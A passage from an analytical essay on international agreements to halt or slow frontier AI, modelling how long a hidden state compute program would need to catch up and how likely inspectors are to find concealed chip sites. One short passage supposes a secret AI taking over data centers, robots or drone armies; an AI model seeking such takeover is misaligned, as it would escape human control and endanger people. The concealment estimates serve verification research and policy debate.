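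Improving an old model could be much quicker than training a new one, so Scher and colleagues also cap further training. The cap is 10²³ FLOP, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. DeepSeek appears to have used about nine times the cap to turn DeepSeek-V3 into V3.2. A thousand H100s could reach the cap in three days.

The agreement would also restrict research. States would ban work that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, and check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and other means. These bans act on a in the formula. If they cut the yearly improvement in methods from threefold to 1.5-fold, a program with 1% of the frontier's compute would need 11.4 years instead of 4.2. Limits on chips alone can't achieve this, although they would slow research that needs large experiments.

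It's hard to say how well a research ban would work against a state that wants to break it. Interviews might expose a company's secret project but would be less useful against a small team that its own government protects. The ban could still help a lot, because such a team would have much less public research to copy.

Even so, a halt that lasts for decades gives a cheater time to catch up. At twofold progress per year, a program with a thousandth of the frontier's compute does so in ten years. Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but warn that advances in AI or in development methods could weaken it. They also say that models trained at the limit will become more capable as methods improve, and their agreement allows the limits to be changed later.

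### Plan A and a rising ceiling

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, proposes slowing the frontier without stopping it for good. Its lead author is Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough for the world to prepare. In their scenario, a deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

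In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, describes the deal, in which the United States and China take joint control of new chip production, locate existing chips and move them to data centers that both sides can audit. From the early 2030s, they raise a shared limit on AI capability, both at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, they pause when AI is about as capable as the best human experts and use that AI to work on making more advanced AI safe.

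A rising ceiling is harder for a hidden program to reach. If the effective compute behind the best permitted model grows by a factor of r each year, the catch-up time becomes:

t = ln(1/s) ÷ (ln a − ln r)

The program catches up only if its methods improve faster than the ceiling rises (a > r). If its relative size is 0.01 and the ceiling doubles every year, a program whose methods improve 1.5-fold a year keeps falling further behind, while one whose methods improve threefold a year catches up in 11.4 years. Under a complete halt, 1.5-fold yearly progress would be enough to catch up in the same time.

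Plan A aims to keep *a* close to or below *r* by raising the ceiling mainly with more chips and holding back new methods. The hidden program can copy leaked methods but not chips. If both sides have the same methods and the permitted developers double their compute each year, the gap between the two sides also doubles each year.

Alexander gives three reasons the parties shouldn't go too slowly. Agreements tend to break down. The JCPOA nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, while the START and New START arms treaties lasted a few decades. Dangerous AI also gets cheaper to train as chips and methods improve. And one side might have hidden some of its chips.

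### How many chips Plan A leaves hidden

Plan A estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project calculates that a program using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and gain a decisive strategic advantage. In their summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox write that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centers that a state could declare.

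In one branch of the scenario, the hidden program has about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, when the world has about 200 million and uses about half of them for AI research and development. Whether 500,000 is small depends on which total it is compared with. The table applies the formula to a frontier that stopped at its early-2029 level. The last row assumes that the largest training run uses 5% of the world's compute, the same guess as in the lag calculation.

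| Compared with | H100-equivalents | Hidden share | Years to catch up, a = 1.5 | a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI chips | 200 million | 0.25% | 14.8 | 5.5 |
| Chips for AI research and development | 100 million | 0.5% | 13.1 | 4.8 |
| Chips for the largest training run | 10 million | 5% | 7.4 | 2.7 |

The last row fits the formula best because a single training run sets the ceiling. A hidden program could put all its chips into one run, while the permitted developers divide theirs among several companies and many experiments. But the comparison with research chips is a better guide to how fast the program could invent its own methods. With 0.5% of the research compute, its progress would probably be closer to 1.5-fold than threefold, unless it could copy from others.

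The branch's hidden program is also small compared with Plan A's own estimates. If 1.5% of 200 million H100-equivalents were missing, the program could have 3 million, six times as many as in the branch. Plan A's median estimate of what China could secretly divert is 1.5 million, before allowing for detection. With 1.5 million, the program in the last row would catch up in 4.7 years at 1.5-fold progress instead of 7.4.

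These times show that the estimate of "more than a decade" depends heavily on slow progress in methods. They don't contradict it, because matching a frontier that has stopped advancing is easier than gaining a decisive advantage over rivals who have hundreds of times as many chips.

Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China was about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, twice the share that Plan A leaves untraced. However, China could declare many of these chips under a treaty, and its government may know where they are even if the US government doesn't. Those 660,000 would be only 0.3% of the stock that Plan A projects for 2029, so chips hidden early soon become a small part of the total if legal production keeps growing.

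In Plan A, build time matters less than the number of chips. Plan A's diversion estimate assumes that China starts a year before the deal. At the efficiency that Epoch AI projects for the site in northern Norway, 500,000 H100-equivalents would need about 200 MW with cooling. If a site of that size took four years to build, like the dug site in the worked case, it would open three years into the deal. That delay is a modest part of a wait of more than a decade, but it would be the main constraint if the program could keep up with methods that improved threefold a year.

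### Whether publishing research helps the cheater

Plan A requires companies to publish their AI research methods, though not their models' weights. Several commenters on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that a hidden program could read the published research. One critic wanted governments to let only vetted researchers see advanced work and to punish anyone who spread it. He worried that someone might otherwise publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware.

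Plan A's supporters reply that publication discourages research, because a company has less reason to spend money on a new method if its competitors can use it immediately. Under Plan A, regulators also restrict research directly. One commenter reported that a member of the project had agreed on a podcast that most of the slowdown in research has to come from regulation.

Restricting publication would also have limited effect on a hidden program. Under the critic's proposal, American and Chinese officials would sit in each other's laboratories, so the two governments most able to run a large secret site would both learn about any breakthrough. Keeping research from the public would mainly stop smaller groups, while either government could still use it in secret. To keep a discovery from both governments, the agreement would have to prevent researchers from making it.

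Another critic doubted that regulators could slow research much. In his scenario, academics tell a small American agency about an important new technique in an Indian company's vague paper. While the agency talks to the Indian regulators, other companies copy the technique, and months pass before the agency asks the President to step in. He thought this kind of regulation could slow progress twofold at most. If methods would otherwise improve threefold a year, a twofold slowdown would reduce that to about 1.7-fold. A program with 1% of the frontier's compute would then take 8.4 years to catch up with a fixed ceiling, twice as long as without the regulation.

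Gundlach and colleagues found in small-scale tests that the most important new methods give larger gains to larger training runs. If they are right, publication may also help a hidden site less than it helps the permitted ones.

### Dismantling the chip supply

The critic who doubted the regulators suggested destroying much of the world's AI hardware instead, along with the chip factories and their equipment. He thought rebuilding the supply chain and training advanced models again would take 10 to 20 years, even if the agreement collapsed. Chips and factories are physical objects, so governments would find them easier to control than ideas.

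A member of the AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but would make a small hidden cluster more important. About 100,000 chips give a cheater little advantage when everyone else has hundreds of millions, but could be decisive if everyone else has almost none. He imagined a hidden program that had improved its methods 10-fold to 100-fold between 2030 and 2040 and was a few years from automating AI research. That works out to 1.3-fold to 1.6-fold a year, close to the slower rate in the tables.

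The critic made several points in response:

- The United States and China would probably not try to cheat, because a government willing to destroy its own chip industry must be very afraid of AI.
- He put the chance that spies would find a hidden program at over 70%, and expected the other side to bomb it.
- A secret AI would be less useful in a world without large data centers, robots or drone armies for it to take over. Building them from nothing would be visible.

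Another commenter objected to the argument from fear, saying that fear might lead the sides to agree on a lower ceiling and then cheat on it, because each could still gain power from a model somewhat better than the other's. This seems right about the incentives, although governments do keep some promises they could gain by breaking.

The third point is stronger, and it applies to Plan A in reverse. The AI Futures Project reports a criticism from Tom Davidson, who compares Plan A's growing stock of chips to "dry tinder". If the agreement collapsed, developers could quickly use those chips for dangerous research. A hidden program in Plan A therefore has much less computing power than its rivals but a more powerful world to exploit if it gets ahead of them. If the rivals discover the program in time, though, they can respond with far more computing power, whereas after a dismantling they would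 have to rely on diplomacy or force.

### Chips that wear out

A halt also cuts a hidden program off from replacement chips. The same critic thought most AI chips break after about five years of use, though he gave no source for the figure. A lifespan that short would be a serious problem for a program that needs eleven years.

The interruptions in Meta's 54-day training run for Llama 3 provide a rough check on a five-year chip life. If each interruption had permanently destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 17% of its chips a year, and 39% would still work after five years, so even under that assumption a five-year life is only roughly right. Technicians can repair many faults, so a real program would probably lose chips more slowly. But the run was too short to show much about how chips age in their fifth or tenth year.

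Companies have usually stopped using chips for frontier training after about four years, but a hidden program that can't buy newer ones has no reason to retire them so early.

If a program's working chips shrink at a continuous rate of w a year, the catch-up time under a fixed ceiling becomes:

t = ln(1/s) ÷ (ln a − w)

Suppose half the chips fail every five years, so that w is 0.14. For a program that starts with 1% of the frontier's compute, the time needed to catch up rises from 11.4 years to 17.3 with 1.5-fold progress a year, but only from 4.2 years to 4.8 with threefold progress. Wear therefore delays slow programs much more than fast ones. If all the chips failed at exactly five years, the slow program would never catch up, while the fast one would catch up about ten months before its chips failed.

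A program could presumably make its chips last longer by running them lightly until its methods were good enough. But this would leave less compute for experiments, so its methods would improve more slowly.

### Time as exposure

When the frontier has stopped, the main cost of a long project is that other states have more time to find it. If the chance of discovery is p each year and each year is independent, the chance of discovery within t years is:

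1 − (1 − p)^t

The table compares the 1.5 years needed for a quick open build, the four years needed for the dug site, and the 11.4-year wait of a program with 1% of the frontier's compute. The yearly chances are illustrative.

| Yearly chance of discovery | Within 1.5 years | Within 4 years | Within 11.4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 19% | 44% |
| 10% | 15% | 34% | 70% |
| 20% | 28% | 59% | 92% |
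| 40% | 54% | 87% | 99.7% |

The critic guesses that spies would find a hidden program with more than 70% probability, which corresponds to a detection chance of roughly 10% a year over the 11.4 years the program needs to catch up. If the chance were 20% a year, the program would have an 8% chance of staying secret that long.

A halt makes an underground site, which is slower to build but better hidden, more attractive relative to a disguised building. While the frontier is moving, digging puts a program months further behind. Under a halt, a program that needs 11.4 years anyway loses nothing by opening its site 16 months later. If digging cut the yearly chance of discovery from 20% to 5%, it would raise the chance of staying secret for all 11.4 years from 8% to 56%.

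The yearly chance of detection probably isn't constant. Construction needs trucks, crews and large deliveries, which mostly stop when the site opens. Other signs, such as heat and electricity use, last as long as the machines run. The number of people who know the secret also grows every year as staff leave and are replaced. Surveillance may improve too. Plan A predicts that lie detectors and better monitoring of data centers will make both sides very confident by 2040 that no hidden program exists.

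A site that stays undiscovered for its first few years is also more likely to be well hidden. Suppose half of all hidden sites have a 40% chance of discovery each year and the other half have a 5% chance. The average chance in the first year is 22.5%. After four years, inspectors have found most of the badly hidden sites, so about 86% of the undiscovered sites are well hidden and the average chance for the next year is 10%. Over 11.4 years, inspectors find 72% of all the sites, compared with the 95% they would have found if the chance had stayed at 22.5%.

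Discovery doesn't always end a project either. Iran finished Natanz after its exposure, and analysts took at least a year to recognize that what they had found in Syria was a reactor. The other parties to an agreement need enough time to respond after they recognize a secret program and before it catches up. They have more time if the program is still many years from the ceiling.

### What size of site could stay hidden

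Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026) estimates the maximum number of chips a hidden program could have. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million were in China, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

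They treat a million chips as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is loose because different owners probably hold the missing chips, and no single state could easily gather them all. Tracing a chip to an owner also doesn't establish where it is. A company under pressure from its government might send some of its recorded chips to a secret site.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors can't rule out actively hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider a 100,000-chip site difficult to conceal. Below 10,000, even sites that nobody tries to hide become hard to find. The cooling equipment for a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-meter container. The world has perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

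The 10,000 figure is based on a single open analysis, in which software searched satellite images for data centers. The software found every site above 10 MW and missed four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other parts of an agreement do. Inspectors can monitor known chips one at a time. If they can also track new chips from the factory, they only have to search for chips that existed when the agreement began. But smaller sites begin to matter as methods improve.

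Matching the estimated frontier of July 2026 took about 400,000 H100s running for half a year. If the frontier had stopped there and research cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.5 each year, 10,000 H100s would be enough after 9.1 years and 1,000 after 14.8 years. If research cut it by a factor of three each year, those times would fall to 3.4 and 5.5 years. A long halt therefore needs either very slow research or inspectors who can find sites with only about 1,000 H100s.

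Eventually a program might not need AI chips at all. Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on scattered consumer devices would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers. He points out that no government could enlist that many devices in secret. The largest successful training run across separate locations has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used AI chips. Under a fixed ceiling, though, the share of devices needed would fall tenfold in about two years with threefold progress a year, or in almost six years with 1.5-fold progress a year.
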